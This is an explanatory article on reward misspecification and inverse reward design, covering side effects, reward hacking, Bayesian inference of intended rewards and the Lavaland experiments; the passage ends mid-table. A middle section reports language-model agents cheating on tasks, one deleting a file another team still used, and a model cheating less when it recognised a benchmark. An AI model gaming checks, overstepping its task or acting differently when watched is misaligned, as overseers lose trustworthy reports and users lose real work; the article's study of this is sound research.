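# Inferring What a Person Wants When the Stated Reward Function May Be Wrong

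## Why a written reward can differ from what a person wants

In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot or other artificial agent learns, largely by trial and error, to earn as high a score as it can. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to states of the world, actions or whole courses of behaviour. Usually an engineer writes this rule, trying to express in numbers an intended outcome such as a clean house or a safe drive. Often the behaviour that scores highest is one nobody wanted. Since about 2000, researchers have asked whether an agent could instead work out the intended rule from what people write, say and do.

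### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The state of the house at each moment covers everything relevant to the job, including where the robot is, which rooms are dirty, how much charge the battery has, and whether the vase in the hall is standing. In each state the robot can take one of several actions, such as rolling forward or switching on its brush. The action leads to a new state, which may be uncertain (a wheel may slip on the rug), so the model gives each possible next state a probability. The states, actions and probabilities, together with a reward function, make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting over time. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action, not on what happened earlier.

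A policy is a rule for what the robot does in each state, possibly with probabilities. One run of a policy, from the start of the morning's work to the end, produces a trajectory: the complete sequence of states and actions. Rewards arrive at different points along the trajectory, and a common way to add them up is to discount the later ones. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total, or return, is

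r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a kitchen worth 10 points now is worth 9 points one step later and about 3.5 points ten steps later. With γ = 1 the timing makes no difference, which suits a job with a fixed end. The value of a policy is the return it earns on average, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines the robot's reward as a weighted sum of features, a form common throughout the field. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, and its weight is the number of points each unit of it adds. Suppose the household values a clean room at 10 points, a minute of noise at −1 and a broken vase at −50. A morning in which the robot cleans three rooms, makes noise for 22 minutes and breaks nothing scores 30 − 22 = 8.

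The true reward is a function that scores behaviour as the person would want it scored. It is debatable whether anyone has one fixed function of this kind, and the engineer who designs a robot may want different things from the family that uses it, but it is simplest to begin with one person and one true reward. The proxy reward is the function that the engineer writes down and the robot maximises.

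### Side effects and reward hacking

Suppose the engineer gives the robot points for rooms and minutes, and forgets the vase. The robot has two routes.

| Route | Rooms | Minutes | Vases broken | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the hall | 3 | 20 | 1 | 10 | −40 |
| Around the vase | 3 | 22 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot goes straight through the hall because the proxy leaves out the vases. A missing feature has, in effect, a weight of zero, so saving two minutes outweighs breaking any number of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this a negative side effect. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, the paper notes, so an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task.

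In the second kind of failure, the engineer includes a measure of the right thing, but the measure stops tracking its purpose. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot's success is usually proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer rewards bleach consumption, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. Scoring well on the proxy in a way that scores badly on the true reward is called reward hacking. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a metric stops being a good metric once someone makes it a target. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives the example of driving, where a higher average speed ordinarily goes with a shorter commute, so speed looks like a fair proxy for journey time. Yet the policy that maximises average speed earns a lower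 true reward than typical human driving does. The correlation holds for the way people normally drive, but a policy strongly optimised for speed need not drive that way.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case, in which an agent was trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would still reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

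Language-model agents, which now write software and do office work, fail in a similar way when an automatic check stands in for the purpose of the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently reduce the rate a lot, though none of the 20 models tested reached zero.

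The exact figures are uncertain, because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker also counts more than reward hacking in the narrow sense. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which is much closer to the broken vase than to the bleach. The rates also depend on the test. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a different benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, whereas the two had similar rates in Gray Swan's tests. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.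 peralice calls these results very tentative, but if they hold up, a model's rate in a test may be low partly because the model recognises the test.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports more controlled experiments with six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate do so.

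### Why adding terms does not close the gap

An engineer who knows about the vase can protect it with a penalty of 50 points. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, describes requirements to avoid such disruptions as implicit safety constraints that people usually attach to a goal without stating them.

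Instead of listing every change a robot should avoid, an engineer might penalize change in general. Amodei and colleagues consider a penalty that grows with the distance between the environment's present state and its initial state. This penalty would give a household robot a reason to stop the family from moving the furniture, because it applies to changes made by anyone. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing is better, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway up the stairs with a heavy box.

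Even the goal itself can need more terms than the designer thinks of. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily miss these conditions until an agent violates them.

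*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise test for whether a proxy is close enough to the true reward to be safe. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. By this definition, the broken vase is also a case of hacking. The paper's example is a robot in a house with three rooms, where the true reward is 1 point for each clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no switch from one set of rooms to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and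 the kitchen.

Small changes in the true reward can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom together and 1 for the kitchen alone, while their true values are 2.5 and 3.

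The reassuring cases disappear once the robot may act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise cleans nothing earns 0.6 on both functions. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two functions rank these robots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Randomising lets an agent adjust those frequencies by small amounts, and two reward functions with genuinely different weights will rank some of the resulting policies differently.

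The theorem uses a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies, whether or not training would ever take an agent from the better policy to the worse. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against reward hacking, but it doesn't show how often hacking happens in practice. On that question, Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

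Testing may not catch a wrong reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a designer makes sure the reward produces the right behaviour in the situations they have in mind, but the robot then encounters others. Suppose the engineer tests the cleaning robot in a showroom flat that contains no vases. The feature "vases broken" is then zero on every trajectory, so its weight has no effect on the reward. The robot behaves the same way whether the weight is −50, 0 or +50, so no amount of testing in that flat can show the engineer that the weight is wrong.

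Testing a reward in more environments helps. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car's reward designer, who picks training environments with varied weather, traffic and road shapes. But it is hard to know which kinds of variety matter. In the experiments of *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), some environments that rules of thumb rated as easy were useful for improving the reward, so a designer who tests only the cases that look hard will miss some faults. Reward design can be difficult even for small tasks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) set its user study in Hungry-Thirsty, a simple simulated domain, because earlier work had found that RL practitioners struggle to design rewards there.

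Patching each fault as it appears works tolerably for a video game, where a failed run does no harm, but less well where the first failure is harmful or goes unnoticed. Better algorithms do not help either. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good optimiser may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed, so a reward that was adequate for one agent may not be adequate for its successor.

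### Treating the reward as unknown

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as its definition. Everything else a person writes, says or does is likewise only evidence about the true reward. An agent built on this principle considers several candidate reward functions and assigns each a probability.

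Bayes' rule says how evidence should change those probabilities. For a candidate reward R and an observation d,

P(R | d) = P(d | R) × P(R) / P(d)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of candidate R before the observation d, and P(R | d) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(d | R) is the probability that the person would have done d if R were the true reward. P(d) is the sum of P(d | R) × P(R) over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

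The rule needs a human model, an assumption that supplies P(d | R). If people always did what was best by their own lights, a single slip would rule out the correct candidate for good. The usual assumption is therefore Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the option)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the sum over all the options turns the results into probabilities. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1.

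Suppose the robot sees its owner carry a vacuum cleaner the long way round the vase. It considers two candidate reward functions. A careful owner's gives 1 for the long way and 0 for the short way, and a hurried owner's gives the reverse. With β = 5, a careful owner takes the long way with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + 1), or about 99.3%, and a hurried owner does so with probability of about 0.7%. With β = 0.2, the probabilities are about 55% and 45%.

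If the robot starts with even odds, one observation at β = 5 makes it 99.3% sure that the owner is careful. At β = 0.2, the same observation makes it only 55% sure, and ten independent choices like it would make it about 88% sure. How much the robot learns from the same choice depends on an assumption about how reliably the owner's choices follow the owner's wishes.

The observation could also be a reward function an engineer has written, a case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call inverse reward design. It could also be much less deliberate. Dragan (2020), in *Learning Intended Costs*, says that people "constantly leak information about what the machine should optimize", including through several kinds of behaviour and even the absence of behaviour. An owner who has lived for years with a vase in the middle of the hall, and has never moved or broken it, has already given the robot some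 evidence of what the owner wants.

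## Treating a written reward as evidence

An engineer writes a reward function with particular surroundings in mind. Inverse reward design (IRD) lets a robot use this fact to infer the true reward from the written one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to cross open ground to a target. Alice expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a proxy that rewards reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the proxy gives it no weight. If the robot later meets lava and follows the proxy literally, it may drive straight across. But a robot that knows where Alice tested the proxy can infer that the missing penalty isn't evidence that lava is harmless, because her tests contained no lava.

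### From the proxy to a posterior

The robot needs five inputs: a set of candidate true rewards, each with a prior probability; a set of proxies Alice might have written; the proxy she did write; a model of the training environment she had in mind; and a model of how a robot would behave in that environment under any given proxy.

One assumption connects these inputs: a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if the behaviour it produces earns more true reward in the training environment. The assumption doesn't cover other environments or require the written weights to resemble the true ones. It fits common practice in at least one field. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gathered accounts of reward design from researchers behind eight publications on self-driving. In all eight cases, they had written a weighted sum, then changed its weights or features by trial and error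 until the learning algorithm produced a satisfactory policy.

As a formula, the assumption is

P(proxy | w) = exp(β × w·φ(proxy)) / Z(w)

w is the list of weights for one candidate reward, and φ(proxy) is the average amount of each feature that the robot would collect in the training environment if it pursued the proxy. The weighted sum w·φ is the value of the robot's behaviour if w is the true reward. The formula is Boltzmann rationality with proxies as the options and β as the designer's reliability. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ) over all the proxies the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

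Suppose Alice can write only one of two proxies, A or B. In the training environment, proxy A leads the robot around the grass and proxy B leads it across two cells of grass. The two routes are the same length. The true weight of a grass cell is either −1 or +1, and the true weight of a lava cell is −10, 0 or +10. All six combinations are equally likely beforehand, and β = 1. Alice writes proxy A.

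If grass is worth −1, A's route scores 0 and B's scores −2, so Alice would choose A with probability e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If grass is worth +1, B's route scores 2 and the probability of choosing A is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²), or about 0.12. Since the priors are equal, the posterior probabilities stand in the same proportion (the figures are rounded):

| | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
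| Grass −1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Grass +1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The robot is now fairly sure that grass is bad, but its beliefs about lava haven't changed, because neither route crosses any. With β = 5, the probability that grass is bad would exceed 0.9999, but the three lava weights would still be equally likely. However much the robot trusts Alice's skill, it can't learn from her proxy about terrain she never tested. The engineer in the showroom flat could not have noticed a wrong weight on vases for the same reason, and a robot that uses IRD takes this limitation into account.

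### The parallel with language

People interpret each other's words in much the same way. "Some of the apples are red" does not strictly rule out that all of them are, but listeners usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe recent models of it as having two levels. The speaker chooses words that would give the right idea to an imagined listener who takes them literally, and the actual listener reasons back from the words to the idea. In IRD, Alice is the speaker, a robot that simply maximises the proxy is the literal listener, and the robot that infers what Alice wants is the actual listener.

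Both kinds of inference depend on what else the person could have said. The robot can learn about grass from Alice's choice of A only because she could have written B. If both proxies had led the robot around the grass, she would have picked A half the time whatever grass was worth, so the robot would have learned nothing from her choice.

### The normalising constant

In the grass example, Z(w) carries all the information. A's route crosses no grass, so exp(w·φ) equals 1 whether grass is good or bad. Only Z differs, at about 1.14 if grass is worth −1 and about 8.39 if it is worth +1. A robot that left Z out would still give even odds on whether grass is good or bad after seeing Alice's choice.

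With two proxies, the sum has two terms. In a realistic problem the weights can take any value, so there are infinitely many possible proxies, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would behave. Comparing candidates with one another cancels the P(d) in Bayes' rule, which is the same for every candidate, but Z(w) changes with the candidate, so the robot still has to calculate it. Statisticians call this kind of likelihood doubly intractable.

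Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. In the simpler one, the robot draws a finite sample of proxies, plans once for each, and adds up the results in place of the full sum. They found that including the candidate w itself in the sample helped. This allows for the possibility that Alice wrote down exactly the true reward.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

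Z(w) ≈ (sum over all trajectories of exp(w·φ(trajectory)))^β

This turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The robot works out how it would have behaved in the training environment under Alice's proxy, then infers the reward as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times. A larger β means the robot assumes Alice is a better designer. In the grass example with β = 1, the answer is again 0.88, because each proxy corresponds to exactly one route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are not surprised that the method works, since they view the proxy as "merely a statement about what behavior is good in the training environment".

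### Planning for the worst candidate

Suppose the robot now works in a place with lava. A shortcut to the target crosses one lava cell. A detour avoids the lava but loses 1 point, and neither route touches grass.

| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Detour | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average weights, so the spread of the posterior does not affect the choice. The average lava weight here is 0, the same as in a literal reading of Alice's proxy, so inference has not changed what the robot does. With prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for the three lava weights, the average would be −2.5 and the robot would take the detour. But training cannot supply that prior,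 so somebody has to build in the belief that unfamiliar ground is more often bad than good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead. It samples weights from the posterior and chooses the trajectory whose lowest score across the samples is highest. In the example, it takes the detour because a worst score of −1 is better than −10.

Because of this caution, the robot gives up 11 points if lava is in fact worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Since training contained neither lava nor gold, the posterior doesn't distinguish them, and a rule that keeps the robot off one keeps it off the other. They expected the remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions, an approach that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up.

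A planner can also penalise uncertainty without assuming the worst case. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small grid in which the agent knows the reward of every tile but one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When the agent plans with average rewards, heading for the unknown tile has a value of 8.0 and going round it has a value of 5.2, so the agent crosses it. When it plans with the average minus two standard deviations, the value of heading for the tile drops to 2.7 and the agent goes round. The multiplier of two sets how cautious the agent is, and the designer has to choose it because the posterior doesn't determine it.

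Worst-case planning also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose the engineer counts lava cells relative to the shortcut, so that the shortcut has 0 and the detour has −1. This doesn't change the world, and a robot that maximises expected reward still takes the shortcut. But for the worst-case planner, the shortcut now scores 0 under every candidate, while the detour scores −1 minus the lava weight, which is −11 if lava is worth +10. The cautious robot therefore drives over the lava. In effect, it treats the shortcut as the safe option and guards against missing lava that might be valuable.

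To prevent this, the planner needs a reference point, some behaviour it scores the same under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. If the reference point is the initial state, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If it is the average of each feature in the training environment, the robot falls back on what it would have done there. The third option compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same weights. The training average worked best in their preliminary comparison, which they attribute to the test maps being similar enough to the training maps that the robot could usually find a route much like those seen in training. They expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

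They also compared two ways of applying the minimum. The robot can use the single set of weights that is worst for the whole trajectory, or it can use the worst weights at each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, because its total may be lower than the total under any single candidate, but it was much more reliable in practice. The whole-trajectory minimum needs one sampled candidate that assigns a bad value to every dangerous kind of terrain, while the stepwise minimum only needs some candidate in the sample to do so for each kind.

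### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell and compared it with the share for a robot that took the proxy literally.

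In the first two conditions the robot could tell the terrain types apart. One condition tested for side effects. The robot had a separate feature for each of the four terrain types, including lava, but no lava had appeared in training. The other tested for reward hacking, using two sensors that each reported grass, dirt or target. The sensors always agreed during training, so a proxy could rely on either one equally well. In the test maps, one sensor reported lava as target and the other reported it as grass. The IRD robot treated both readings as possibly relevant and headed for a target on which the sensors agreed. Unlike the literal robot, it reliably avoided lava in these simple conditions.

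The next two conditions removed the lava feature. Each cell produced 50 noisy numbers whose averages and spread depended on the terrain. The intended proxy gave 1 point for a target cell, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the experimenters used two methods to convert it into a reward the robot could compute. In the raw-observation condition, they took 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear formula from the 50 numbers to the points. The IRD robot's results were close to those of the first conditions. It could avoid lava without having a concept of it because many weightings of the 50 numbers gave similar rewards for dirt, grass and targets but very different rewards for lava, and worst-case planning steered the robot away from cells where the possible rewards differed.

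In the classifier condition, a program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigned points based on the label. Every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, and with several lava cells on a map, there was a good chance it would label at least one as a target. The IRD robot also did worse because its inference had to use weights on the raw numbers to reproduce behaviour based on labels. This condition most resembles the many real robots whose perception systems sort the world into categories before any reward applies.

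No people took part in these experiments. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the first two conditions and fixed them in advance in the other two. Lavaland therefore shows that the inference and the planning work when their assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether engineers choose proxies as they do in the model.

### Worst cases in larger problems

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply worst-case planning to larger problems and do without a posterior. They start with a written proxy and a reference policy, which is some known way of behaving. Borrowing a definition from *Correlated Proxies*, they consider every reward function that has a chosen correlation r with the proxy over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The agent looks for the policy that does best under the worst of these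 functions. Liu and colleagues solve for the worst function exactly, which leaves the agent to maximise

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a variance of 1. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes. At r = 0.9 the second term has about half the weight of the first, and at r = 0.3 it has more than three times the weight. The agent therefore stays closer to the reference policy when the proxy is less trustworthy.

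The reference policy also serves as the reference point that worst-case planning needs, because every candidate reward function gives it the same average score. Actions the policy never takes correspond to lava. The correlation doesn't limit their reward, so their worst case is arbitrarily bad.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering grid and a language model trained on human feedback. They compared it with an earlier method that optimises a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. The new method's policies did better in the worst case, as expected, since they were trained for it. More importantly, they remained competitive on the true reward, so the extra caution did not reduce performance much in these settings.

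To rule out absurd rewards, Liu and colleagues also built a version that considers only weighted sums of known features. Its advantage shrank when they evaluated it with features left out of training. Both versions need a value for r, and there is no principled way to choose one. They searched several values and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose.

### One proxy per environment

The same inference can make rewards easier to write. Normally a designer looks for a single function that works in every training environment, and a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* introduces independent reward design, in which the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment. The robot treats the proxies as separate observations of a common reward and multiplies their likelihoods to get one posterior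 over that reward.

For example, suppose Alice adds a second training environment with lava and no grass, where the robot can cross one lava cell or lose 1 point going round. She writes a proxy that sends it round. With β = 1 and the same three lava weights as before, the probability that lava is worth −10 rises from a third to 0.79, while the probability of 0 falls to 0.21 and that of +10 falls to almost 0. The average lava weight is now about −7.9, so even a robot that maximises expected reward takes the detour in deployment. Independent reward design uses that simpler rule. It's a reasonable choice when every important feature appears in some training environment, but it doesn't protect against features missing from all of them.

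Two user studies compared this approach, independent design, with writing one reward for all the environments at once. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Averaged over both studies, independent design took 51.4% less time and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8% less regret in environments the participants had not seen. Regret is the amount of true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour.

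To test whether part of that gain came from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task, the experimenters applied the same inference to the single rewards. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, as IRD predicts, but independent design still did significantly better in both studies.

In further grid-world experiments, the average gains from independent design were smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Its advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five present, the designer has to balance them all at once even when designing independently, and with only two, the task is easy with either method. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

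The participants saw the trajectory they were supposed to produce and only had to find weights that reproduced it. In real design work, an engineer usually also has to decide what good behaviour looks like, and splitting the work by environment may not make that easier.

### Where the inference breaks down

IRD requires a lot of planning because it must solve the training environment separately for each possible proxy. It requires even more when the robot also chooses what to show the designer next. The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, which proposes test environments to the designer, must solve one planning problem for every sampled reward in every environment it considers. With 1,000 samples and 100 environments, that would be 100,000 problems per update. This is feasible for a simplified driving simulator with a fast planner, but not where each solution means training a policy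 by reinforcement learning.

Automated reward design may ease this difficulty, since it already involves many training runs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods for iterative reward design (also abbreviated IRD), in which a language model writes reward code, examines the resulting policies and revises the code. In each round of Eureka, for example, the language model writes eight reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each and keeps the best. The sampling approximation to Z(w) needs exactly these rejected rewards and their policies. But the posterior would then describe the signal used to choose the best reward, which is a benchmark score in some of these methods and the rating of a model that watches images of the robot in others.

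A second limit is that the candidates must include the true reward or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only weighted sums of features, and they note that if Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum would represent the true reward well. A penalty on red, for instance, would fall on brown dirt as well as lava. More evidence would not help, because it can only shift probability among the existing candidates.

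The robot also has to know the training environment as the designer understood it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who confuses a switch that leads to a safe state with one that leads to an unsafe state, and so rewards the robot for pressing the wrong one. If the robot assumes she understood the switches, IRD will lead it to infer that she wanted the unsafe state. Any reward that would bring the robot to safety looks wrong to her, so no single reward function is right in both her model of the world and the robot's.

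Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran tests on five kinds of grid world in which the designer had slightly false beliefs about the map. A version of IRD violated between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations on average, depending on the grid. Their own method violated none, but it could ask the designer questions. The comparison also puts IRD at a disadvantage because this version did not compute the posterior and worked from fixed lists of states that the designer might want the robot to visit or avoid, so the example of the switches is a stronger argument than these tests.

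Another objection is to the central assumption that the written proxy works well where the designer tested it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that this assumption fails in the reward-hacking benchmarks they use, where maximising the proxy produces bad behaviour in the environment it was meant for. Similarly, if an IRD agent assumed that the designers in the CoastRunners case had chosen the game's score with that course in mind and had seen the result, it would infer that they probably wanted the boat to go round in circles.

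Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from the proxy and learn a correction to it from human comparisons between the resulting behaviour and that of a reference policy. The method discourages changes where the proxy and the human agree, and where they disagree it tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better. On those benchmarks it matched or outperformed methods that learned a reward from scratch, with far fewer comparisons.

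Standard benchmarks also contain rewards that fail in the environment they were written for. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid-robot tasks, each with a hand-written reward. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of that reward, and two of the paper's authors, acting as raters, judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well on the walking and crawling tasks. With only two raters, both from the paper itself, the study is very small, but few people would call rocking in place walking. A benchmark's reward is weak evidence of what its designers wanted unless someone has watched how an agent behaves when maximising it.

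Finally, IRD assumes that designers make random errors, but real errors are often biased in one direction. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent trained on the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent's reward function gave credit for being close to success, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. That reward function was learned, but people make similar mistakes when they write one by hand. Mechergui and Sreedharan observe that designers commonly write both the goal and their idea of how to reach it into the reward.

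Errors in the same direction are especially harmful when the robot combines several proxies as if they were independent. Suppose grass is worth +1, but Alice habitually writes proxies that avoid it. One such proxy makes the robot 88% sure that grass is bad. With five of them, from five environments like the first, the robot multiplies the odds to about 22,000 to 1 and becomes more than 99.99% sure, wrongly, that grass is bad.

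## Reading preferences from demonstrations, comparisons and other behaviour

Other kinds of evidence can expose a mistake that a designer repeats in every written reward. People do the task themselves, say which of two attempts they prefer, push the robot aside, tell it to keep off the rug, or switch it off. These actions all depend partly on what they want. The earliest methods used only demonstrations.

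### From demonstrations to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the behaviour is optimal and identifies the reward functions consistent with it. A great many are, including a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because every policy then scores the same. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. This gives a single answer that a computer can find efficiently, but the preference for sharp separation is a rule of thumb and doesn't come from the data.

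Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their driving example, a robot can then do as well as the driver without finding the right weights. If its average for every feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, equals the driver's, it earns the same expected reward as the driver whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for weights under which the driver outscores every policy found so far, adds the best policy for those weights to the list, and repeats until the driver's lead is small. A robot that matches the driver's averages also reproduces the driver's mistakes.

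Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes and gave up the search for a single answer. They describe an expert who keeps returning to one state. From there, the expert's usual action leads back to the same state 40% of the time and to each of two others 30% of the time. The reward could lie in any of the three states, so they assign probabilities to the candidates. Their human model applies Boltzmann rationality to each step:

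P(action | R) ∝ exp(β × Q(action))

Q(action) is the return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, so an action can be likely because of where it leads, even if it earns no immediate reward. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their Bayesian method. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method picks the most probable reward function under a prior in which most states are likely to have rewards near zero. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and slightly imperfect simulated experts, the Bayesian method recovered substantially better rewards and policies.

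Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar model for whole trajectories, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Among distributions that reproduce the demonstrator's average features, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. The researchers fitted it to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxis to learn which kinds of road the drivers preferred.

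### A walk around a rug

Suppose a person can walk to the door across three rug cells or take a route that avoids the rug but is two steps longer. Each step costs 1 point. The penalty for a rug cell is either 0 or 2, and the robot considers both equally likely. The person goes round. Leaving out the steps that both routes share, the scores and probabilities are:

| Rug penalty | Score of direct route | Score of detour | P(detour) if β = 1 | P(detour) if β = 0.1 |
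|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
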